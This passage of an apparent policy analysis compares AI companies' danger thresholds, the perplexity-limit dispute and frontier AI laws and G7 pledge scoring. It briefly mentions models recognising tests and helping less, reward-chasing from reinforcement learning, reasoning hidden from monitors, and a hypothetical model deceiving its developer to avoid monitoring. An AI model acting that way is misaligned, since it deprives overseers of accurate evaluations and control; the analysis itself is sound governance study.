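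The calculation leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the extra high-volume crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The calculation also counts only extra attempts. If existing attackers used the model too and achieved the higher success rates assumed for the six less sophisticated types of attack, the total would rise to about $164 billion. For advanced attacks on companies, the paper estimates the chance of success at 60 per cent from the simulated network and at 8.4 per cent by multiplying the chances at each stage. Anterola and colleagues use the higher figure without resolving the difference.

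A model would cross their proposed minimum threshold for cyber risk by completing the whole simulated attack with a fixed computing budget. They had tried to translate everything into harm, but this threshold measures capability and does not use the dollar figures. It is probably the better choice for now, because outsiders can run the test.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. But the lower end of the interval they chose (Clopper–Pearson) is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so the rule doesn't prevent this. Ten attempts can also miss a real ability, since a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten. The number of attempts is therefore a setting too, and companies that agreed on the test but not on how often to run it could reach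 different conclusions about the same model.

### Why biological risk has no figure

The same formula gives no usable number for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks in modern times are so rare that Anterola and colleagues treat the base rate as effectively zero. Researchers have no record to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm per success from. Experts can supply estimates, but these can't be checked against past attacks the way cybercrime estimates can.

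Tests of AI models do not fill the gap. Some stages of an attack depend mainly on information, and others on practical skill and materials. Models already do very well on many tests of information, but if a practical stage remains nearly impossible for most people, knowing much more may hardly change their overall chance of success. Anterola and colleagues add that automated laboratories and specialised biological software are lowering the practical barriers, so this limit may not last.

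The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic's trials of how much a model's help improved people's performance. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of a signal level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. A model might also have given less help if it recognised the trial as a test.

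Even a reliable score of 2 could not be converted into an estimate of expected harm, because doubling the score on a laboratory plan may not double the chance of a successful attack. Anterola and colleagues therefore do not set a threshold, but they say a future one should include expert estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages. Their decision not to set one seems right. All three companies word their lower thresholds similarly, but they lack a shared way to tell when a model has crossed them.

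### Twice as fast or five times as fast

Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of AI progress instead. They propose a minimum threshold of progress five times faster than trend for three months, because they think all three companies' wording already implies it.

The argument compares the thresholds by how much extra progress they require. Under Anthropic's threshold, a year at double speed produces two years of progress, 12 months more than normal. Under OpenAI's, three months at five times the normal speed produces 15 months of progress, also 12 more than normal. The two match only if OpenAI's "several months" means three. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold requires 24 extra months. The match also assumes that progress in 2024, OpenAI's baseline, was as fast as the average for 2018 to 2024.

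To measure progress, Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate the rate from the scores (C) and release dates (t) of two of a company's models at least three months apart, and divide it by the company's earlier trend:

speed-up = [(C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)] / trend

On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, based on two models from 2024 and early 2025, was 16.4 points a year, so Anthropic's progress had become 2.7 times as fast. Mythos Preview would have had to score about 175 to cross the proposed threshold.

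This proposal is the most practical of the three, because anyone with the scores can repeat the calculation. The calculation does not show whether AI caused the speed-up, which could also come from more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress makes other risks worse whatever the cause. The calculation also detects only acceleration that happened before the newest model was available to help with research.

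Events in November 2026 showed how much the choice of multiple matters. METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its own threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's findings and promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy.

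No speed in METR's range is close to five times the trend. The two thresholds may represent the same amount of extra progress over their chosen periods, but a company could double its pace for years without crossing the proposed minimum. Anterola and colleagues intend it only as a minimum, so companies could keep stricter thresholds. But if they all adopted only the minimum, they would converge on the same setting and lose the earlier warning that Anthropic's threshold provides.

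### The dispute over perplexity

By late 2026, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing thresholds that would limit the development of models as well as their release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the companies' existing frameworks had been good for their time but had covered the deployment of finished models rather than their development, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026).

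In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become. The limits could rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. At the first limit, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman favour measuring capability by perplexity, "used alongside other evaluations".

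Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers give the model text that it has not seen in training and record the probability it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is called the loss, and

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower scores are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for the measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gave the company's scores. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it fell below 0.8 as models began to make major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2.

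Pachocki argues that new abilities emerge mostly from pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results), mostly bring out existing abilities. Ordinary benchmarks go out of date as models master them, and testers cannot write a benchmark for an ability they have not thought of. A limit on loss would not require testers to think of each ability in advance.

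Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool. But he argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, chiefly that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

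| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is more than a year of progress at the trend rate Anterola and colleagues calculated for Anthropic, though the two sets of scores may not be exactly comparable.

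Pachocki had already conceded much of this. Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses he acknowledged in his own post, including that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. He and Kaplan therefore agree on the basic facts, and both want companies to share measurements, combine several of them and make progress depend on human oversight. Kaplan's figures show that a limit on loss would not hold capability constant, but they do not refute Pachocki's narrower claim that pretraining is the source of unexpected kinds of ability.

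They disagree more about how companies would respond to such a limit. Kaplan expects companies to do more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes a related objection from Anthropic, that companies could spend the delay finding better training methods. Kaplan also points out that Anthropic's models with more pretraining have recently scored slightly better on automated tests of misaligned behaviour, although the models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes those results harder to trust.

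OpenAI is concerned that more capable models are harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, but thinks developers can keep track of specific kinds of misconduct by making the monitoring models stronger too. He would rely on a combination of capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors based at the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

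The companies also differ over who should enforce a limit. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI proposes an agreement among companies, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a law. Like the American objections to global AI governance, this dispute is about delegation.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, an outside assessment, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude that a perplexity limit would help but that other ways of slowing development would work better. Like Kaplan, they worry that companies would game the limit. A company would want its model to score worse than its real ability warrants, and a capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Companies could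 also accumulate better training methods without using them, so capabilities could jump suddenly if a company broke the limit. Even so, they think a temporary delay would be worth having if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

Even if the companies agreed on a common limit, they could not currently apply it, because they calculate loss on different collections of text. A loss of 0.8 at OpenAI is therefore not equivalent to 0.8 at Anthropic. Larsen and his co-authors think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Deciding where to set the limit is harder. Pachocki expects further surprising abilities when OpenAI's loss falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he has not proposed a first limit or a date for one.

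## Frontier AI laws in the EU, California, New York and South Korea

AI companies have no common unit for their danger thresholds, but legislators have mostly settled on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California, New York and South Korea set their thresholds at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and the European Union set its at 10^25.

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and heavier duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable models. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers of frontier models. South Korea's framework act both promotes and regulates the AI industry, and leaves most of the specific figures to a government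 decree.

These four regimes are not a representative sample of the world. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU with seven countries, including Britain, which relies on its existing regulators, and Japan, whose AI law has no penalties for companies. A study that includes only jurisdictions with a frontier AI law will find complete agreement on policy presence, because they were selected for having one.

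### Four regimes by level

The table shows the position in December 2026. Entries are binding unless marked otherwise.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; Code voluntary | In force since January 2026 | Adopted, but delayed until 1 January 2027 | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |
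| **Stated purpose** | A working internal market and trustworthy AI, with protection for health, safety and rights | More transparency | More transparency | Rights and dignity, quality of life, national competitiveness |
| **Instruments** | | | | |
| Safety framework | Duty to assess and reduce risks; written framework voluntary (Code) | Large developers must publish and follow one | Same, but "in detail" | Risk management system, with results sent to the ministry |
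| Incident reports | Required | Required | Required | Developers must monitor and respond to incidents |
| Outside assessment | Voluntary (Code), with exceptions | Large developers must disclose how far they used it | Same | Not required |
| Penalties | Fines | Civil penalties | Civil penalties | Administrative fines |
| **Settings** | | | | |
| Computing threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26, with further conditions |
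| Company size | None | Over $500 million in annual revenue for full duties | Same | None for safety duties |
| Reporting deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Code, voluntary) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None in the act |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
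| Catastrophic harm | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same | No figure |

California and the EU share two of the four instruments (incident reports and penalties), or three if the Code's written framework counts as equivalent to a legal duty. They share none of the five settings. California and New York share all four instruments and three of the settings. Both pairs agree more on instruments than on settings, as in the environmental study.

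The laws' stated purposes differ more than that pattern suggests. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) describes whistleblower protections and public information as "key instruments to increase transparency", which makes transparency the goal. In the EU, transparency is one means of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law, lists these aims. But the EU and Korean purpose clauses belong to much broader statutes, and California's legislators also refer to catastrophic risks. A coder using more abstract categories could reasonably record protecting the public as the goal of all four regimes.

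CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine texts: six state bills, the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. It finds that they converge on how to govern frontier models but differ on which models and risks to cover. All nine call for risk assessment, risk mitigation and a safety framework that is published in some form.

CSIS somewhat exaggerates the divergence on harm, however, because it compares the American definition of catastrophic risk with the EU's definition of a "serious incident". The American definition mainly determines which dangers a company must plan for, while the EU's determines what it must report. A single death can meet the EU's definition. California's closer equivalent is a "critical safety incident", which can be one injury caused by loss of control over a model.

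The lists of risks that companies must plan for are fairly similar. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that California and the Code both cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. California adds serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and the Code adds harmful manipulation.

### How similar are 10^25 and 10^26?

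The pair approach gives two thresholds a higher score the smaller the gap between them is relative to a reference range, R. The sample contains only two values, so if R is the largest gap in the sample, the gap between the EU and each of the others equals R, and each of those pairs scores 0 on any scale. Seeing the effect of scale requires an R from outside the sample, such as the range from 10^23 to 10^26. The EU generally treats a model above 10^23 as general-purpose.

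On raw values, the EU and California are then almost as far apart as possible:

1 − (10^26 − 10^25) / (10^26 − 10^23) = 0.10

On a logarithmic scale, which compares the exponents, they are fairly close:

1 − (26 − 25) / (26 − 23) = 0.67

The top of the range also affects the result. CSIS suggests that the frontier may move to 10^27 operations or more, so a researcher could reasonably extend the range.

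| Reference range | EU and California, raw | EU and California, logarithmic | All six pairs, raw | All six pairs, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 to 10^26 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 10^23 to 10^27 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

On raw values, extending the range turns near-total disagreement into near-total agreement, although no law has changed. The logarithmic score moves much less, but it depends on the bottom of the range instead. If the range started at 10^20 and ended at 10^26, the score would be 0.83. (The coefficient of variation is no way out. It is 0.50 on the raw values, and on logarithms it changes with the unit of computing.)

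The logarithmic scale suits this subject better, because developers increase computing power by multiples and a tenfold gap has the same meaning at any level. But neither scale measures how many models each threshold covers. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU threshold therefore covered about eighteen of the listed models and the other thresholds covered three, an overlap of 17 per cent.

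That figure is rough because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use. The three largest models on the list came from xAI and OpenAI, yet Kodama and Chen treat Google and Anthropic as subject to California's law too. The overlap will also change as models grow. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If most new frontier models pass both thresholds, the sets of models the laws cover will become more alike even without amendments.

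The choice of jurisdictions also affects the average. Illinois adopted the 10^26 threshold in July 2026, and adding the state to the comparison would raise the first raw average from 0.55 to 0.64 without any change in the original four.

### Who falls under the same threshold

A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained on 2 × 10^26 operations would exceed every compute threshold, but its duties would differ by jurisdiction. In California and New York, it would have to publish a basic report on the model and report critical incidents, but it would not need a safety framework because its revenue is below $500 million. The EU has no revenue test, so the start-up would have the full set of duties for systemic risk. In South Korea, it would have duties only if the model also used the most advanced technology and posed a broad risk to life, safety or basic rights.

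The EU's threshold of 10^25 is only a presumption. The European Commission's *Article 51* also lets the Commission designate models below the threshold, and requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). In California, a state department must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

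The EU also counts operations slightly differently from California and New York. The two states count those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU's rule, in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, covers activities that improve a model before release, including generating synthetic training data. A developer that uses one model to write a large amount of training text for another could reach a given number of operations sooner under the EU's method.

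The EU's law has a lower threshold but is narrower in some respects. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. California and New York require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and normally to send the state a summary every three months. A model that a company keeps for its own researchers could fall under the American laws and largely outside the European one. Unlike California, New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

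### What companies must report, and to whom

Three of the regimes require incident reports, but they define incidents differently. The next table applies their rules to four invented events, using the Code's deadlines for the EU.

| Event | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report | No report |
| A model escapes its developer's control and causes one death | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
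| A model cuts off a city's power, causing $200 million in damage but no injuries | 2 days | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| Outside a test, a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, which materially raises catastrophic risk | No report unless a listed harm follows | 15 days | 72 hours |

New York ranks as the strictest if only deadlines are compared, but its law probably does not require anyone to report the theft or the power cut. Its reporting period can also start earlier than California's. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the period starts when a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, whereas California's starts at discovery.

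The EU deadlines are less binding than the American ones because they appear only in the Code. The AI Act itself requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, must show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act. Kodama and Chen note that these companies may also face more requests for information. Refusing to sign therefore puts an extra burden on a company, which makes the Code firmer than a summit pledge but weaker than a statute.

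The reports also go to bodies with different powers. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews them and publishes an anonymised summary each year, but only the state's Attorney General can seek a fine, and must do so in court. New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, consider further reporting requirements and charge large developers for its running costs. It can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of its ownership and contacts, but the Attorney General handles the larger penalties. The European Commission can demand information, test a model itself, order its withdrawal from the market and impose fines. South Korea's science ministry can investigate and order a company to correct a violation, and a frontier developer that breaks its safety duties risks a fine only if it ignores the order.

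The EU would score well above California on the delegation scale used earlier for summit texts, though both would get the same mark for requiring incident reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The advocacy group has a point about the lack of inspection powers, but the state will also have incident reports and quarterly summaries.

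Fines are hard to compare because the EU's maximum depends on a company's turnover, while the others are fixed sums. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the EU maximum is €15 million. For a company with $20 billion, it is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Any similarity score for fines therefore depends on the company revenue the researcher assumes.

California and New York also leave some of the most important settings to the companies. A large developer must define its own thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and can be fined for breaking its own framework. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for these frameworks. The same law can therefore require different things of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, because their thresholds differ. This makes voluntary promises enforceable,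 but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### China's filing and labelling rules

China uses different instruments to regulate competitors of many of the same companies. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities before offering the service to the public. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

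China's rules have no computing threshold, so a similarity score for thresholds would be 0 between China and each of the four regimes. The 0 would reflect China's different main trigger, a service's public reach, rather than a disagreement about the right number. A small chatbot may therefore need to file in China, while a huge model used only inside a company may not. The reverse is true in California. On labelling, China is closer to the EU and South Korea than either of them is to California, because all three require labels for some AI-generated content and California's SB 53 does not.

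### How New York's bill came to match California's

New York provides the clearest evidence of copying of the cases so far, because its bill changed publicly after California passed its law. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version in March 2026.

| | New York, June 2025 | California, September 2025 | New York, March 2026 |
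|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Size test | Over $100 million in computing costs | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Catastrophic harm | 100 people seriously injured or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Same as California |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
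| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

The details of the earlier bill come from MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* and *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, and from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

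New York's text moved towards a chosen model, a pattern called delta-convergence. Before the rewrite, it matched California's on one of the six items. Afterwards it matched on five if items missing from both texts count as matches, and on three if they do not. Counting them is easier to justify than usual here, at least for audits, because both legislatures had considered audit requirements. According to CSIS, California added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before passage.

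Hochul objected in her memorandum that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* confirms that the agreement included closer alignment with California.

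The shared wording is also strong evidence that New York's law drew on California's. Both laws open by praising their state's leading role in AI and its "remarkable public and private universities", and both list wildfire forecasting among AI's benefits, though wildfires are a more obvious concern in California than in New York. Their definitions of catastrophic risk match almost word for word.

New York's drafters copied only part of California's law. They kept the 72-hour deadline, added the new office, left out California's whistleblower protections and changed the sentence on safety frameworks. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" ten topics, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same ten. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the required frameworks identical, whereas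 Kodama and Chen conclude that New York's must be more detailed. A program comparing sentences would probably rate the two requirements as identical because the topics match, but a document that satisfies California's wording could be too vague for New York's.

Illinois also modeled its act on California's law but restored the audit requirement. The act requires annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, though most of the duties start in 2028. Summaries of these laws need checking against the texts. CSIS gives Illinois's reporting deadline as 15 days, and WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a one-off audit, which does not appear in New York's final act.

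### Company practice, shared advisers and an American number

California and New York also borrowed from the companies. California's legislators wrote that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice" but that not all of them disclosed enough, and New York's legislators repeated the point. The law thus made a voluntary instrument mandatory, which helps to explain why the ten topics resemble the elements METR had found in company policies.

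The evidence that the EU Code borrowed from company frameworks is less direct. CSIS describes an Oxford study that found substantial alignment between the two, and the first of those frameworks appeared almost two years before the Code. This is consistent with borrowing, but the drafters could also have taken the same ideas from risk management in other industries.

Some of the people who helped draft the EU's code for AI models were also involved in debates over American legislation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio as chair of a working group. CSIS notes that he had earlier supported SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for another part of the Code and co-wrote the report on which California based SB 53. Many of the same companies and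 campaign groups took part in both the EU and the US. CSIS therefore describes the regimes as evolving together, and doubts that the EU simply exported its rules. Ideas could have spread through these shared participants, but the overlap does not establish where any particular clause originated.

The figure of 10^26 has a clearer origin. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used it for certain reporting duties, and CSIS calls that order the reference point for most of the state bills. The order was no longer in force when the three states passed their laws, but they kept the figure. South Korea may also have borrowed it, but could have arrived at it independently, since a government looking for a round number above the training compute of most existing models had few to choose from. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. If Congress does,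 the California and New York provisions in the first table might no longer apply.

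## Scoring whether governments and companies kept their pledges

Unlike a developer that breaks California's AI law, a government that ignores a pledge it made at a summit can't be fined. Outside researchers can still check what the government did afterwards and publish a compliance score, which rates how far a party kept its pledge. This score compares each party with its own pledge, whereas a similarity score compares parties with each other, so two governments can both earn full marks for compliance without having done anything alike.

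The G7 Research Group, a volunteer network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto, has scored the G7 in this way since 1996. It rates eight members: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

### From a sentence to a score

After each summit, the group picks about 20 of the leaders' commitments that it considers priorities. Analysts define the important words in each one, often with a dictionary, and write rules for three scores:

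- +1 for full compliance
- 0 for partial compliance or work in progress
- −1 for failing to comply or acting against the commitment

They then search public sources for what each member did after the summit and average the eight scores. The group also publishes each score as a percentage:

percentage = (score + 1) / 2 × 100

The scoring rules can be elaborate. At their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, G7 leaders promised to help equip people for jobs in quantum technology, including women and "communities left behind by globalization". The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) identifies two target groups, three goals and four instruments in this sentence. To earn +1, a member had to address both groups, take at least three strong actions towards at least two of the goals, and support at least three of the instruments. Funding a national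 programme counts as a strong action, while holding a conference that leads to nothing new counts as a weak one.

The group separates goals from instruments differently than this report does. Its three "goals" are to support initiatives, exchange best practices and promote workforce policies, all of which are means to a workforce with quantum skills.

The rules also leave room for judgement. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen give two versions of the test for partial compliance. A single strong action can be enough in one version, but the other requires two. The first evidence for Canada's +1 is a grant of 656,053 Canadian dollars to make workplaces more inclusive for women with episodic disabilities. Their project description mentions training and careers but not quantum technology.

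Different instruments can earn the same score. In 2024, G7 leaders promised to work towards AI that promotes inclusion and equal opportunities at work. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave +1 to any member that took at least four strong actions, such as funding research, retraining workers, changing school curricula or regulating AI to protect workers. A government that passed four regulations would therefore have scored the same as one that paid for four training schemes. Seven members received +1 and France received 0, for an average of +0.88.

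### The June 2026 results

The leaders made 148 commitments at Kananaskis, and the group assessed 20 of them up to 1 June 2026. The average score was +0.61, or 80 per cent.

The 80 per cent average summarises 160 scores (20 commitments for each of eight members), of which 106 were +1, 45 were 0 and 9 were −1. Members fully complied in 66 per cent of cases. The average is higher because the formula gives 50 per cent for partial compliance.

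Two of the 20 commitments were mainly about AI. In one, leaders promised to "sustain investments" in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI, including through access to computing power. In the other, they promised to adopt AI to help build secure, resilient and affordable energy systems and supply chains. The table shows both, along with two commitments on critical minerals.

| | Canada | France | Germany | Italy | Japan | UK | US | EU | Average |
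|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for small firms | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.75 |
| AI for energy | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +0.75 |
| Critical minerals projects | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.63 |
| Critical minerals roadmap | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.38 |

For small firms, six members scored +1 and two scored 0, so the average is 6 / 8 = +0.75. The formula converts this to 87.5 per cent, which the group rounds to 88. The average had been +0.50 in December 2025.

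An average compliance score can hide how members divided, just as an average similarity score can hide two blocs of countries. A pledge to support countries with debt problems and a pledge to build a common understanding of transnational repression (governments' intimidation of people abroad) both scored +0.13, but members were much more divided on the second. On debt, two members complied fully, five partly, and the United States not at all. On repression, four complied fully, Japan partly, and France, Germany and Italy not at all.

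The average score also depends on which commitments are assessed. *G7 France*, a book published for the 2026 summit at Évian, counts 70 commitments on technology at Kananaskis, of which about 47 (just over 67 per cent) concerned AI. The group scored two that were mainly about AI. Digital commitments made up nearly half of the total but only six of the 20 assessed. Those six averaged +0.81 and the other fourteen +0.52. If digital commitments had made up the same share of the sample as of the total, and the unassessed commitments of each type had scored like the assessed ones, the overall average would have been about +0.66.

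The average was lower than the +0.91 for Hiroshima in 2023 and the +0.83 for Apulia in 2024. This does not establish that governments became less reliable, because the group assessed a different set of promises each year. The leaders also made far more promises at the earlier summits, with 653 at Hiroshima and 469 at Apulia, according to *G7 France*.

### How six governments helped small firms

The pledge on small firms comes from an AI adoption roadmap published by the Prime Minister of Canada. Its stated goal is to create the conditions for small firms to "access, understand, and adopt AI". G7 members later supplied examples of what they were doing, which appear in *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap* from Canada's industry ministry, ISED. The G7 Research Group hosts a copy of the list, but the governments chose the examples, which may differ from the evidence behind the scores.

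The next table gives one measure for each member, choosing the one most clearly aimed at small firms.

| Member | Score | Measure | Main instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | +1 | $174 million over three years, mostly for programmes that help firms adopt AI | Programme funding |
| EU | +1 | A €200 billion initiative for public and private investment in AI, with small firms as one focus | Finance |
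| France | +1 | A €24 million fund that guarantees bank loans for AI projects | Finance |
| Germany | +1 | A "living lab" where small firms develop and apply AI | Advice and testing |
| Italy | +1 | Eight centres that offer guidance and training | Advice and testing |
| UK | +1 | Supercomputers that small firms can use free of charge | Public computing |
| Japan | 0 | None that names small firms | – |
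| US | 0 | None that names small firms | – |

Japan and the United States are the only two members with partial scores and the only two whose entries never mention small firms. Japan listed its AI law, a national plan and a large budget for skills, computing and research. The United States listed its AI Action Plan, a programme of AI-driven science and several executive orders. The partial scores therefore look reasonable, although small firms may benefit from such general measures.

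The members complied almost perfectly, but often with different instruments. The six with full marks form 15 pairs, and only two of these pairs (13 per cent) used the same main instrument: the EU with France, and Germany with Italy.

As with renewable electricity, the result depends on the list of types. Separating loan guarantees from investment, and training centres from test facilities, would leave no matches. Treating programme funding as finance would raise the match rate to 4 of 15, or 27 per cent, and a single category of "public support" would make all 15 pairs match. Recording only one instrument per member also misses some overlap, because Canada, like Britain, is paying for public supercomputers.

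The pledge committed governments to keep investing in adoption programmes but let them choose the type of programme and the amount, which explains much of this variety. A government can keep such a promise with almost any mixture of loans, training and computing, so the score of +0.75 is evidence of shared effort towards a goal but very little evidence of convergence on the means.

### Would they have done it anyway?

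Many of the listed measures were under way before the leaders met. Germany's entry includes spending since 2018, Britain launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, and Japan passed its AI law in May 2025. The group's analysts count only actions taken after the summit, but a government can comply by continuing an old policy. Under the group's definition of "promote", a common verb in these pledges, a member's effort "should not have to be a new initiative".

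Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made the best-known objection to drawing large conclusions from this kind of compliance, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They argued that states choose which treaties to sign, and may mostly sign ones that require little of them. They were replying to scholars who had observed that states usually keep their treaties and inferred that penalties matter little.

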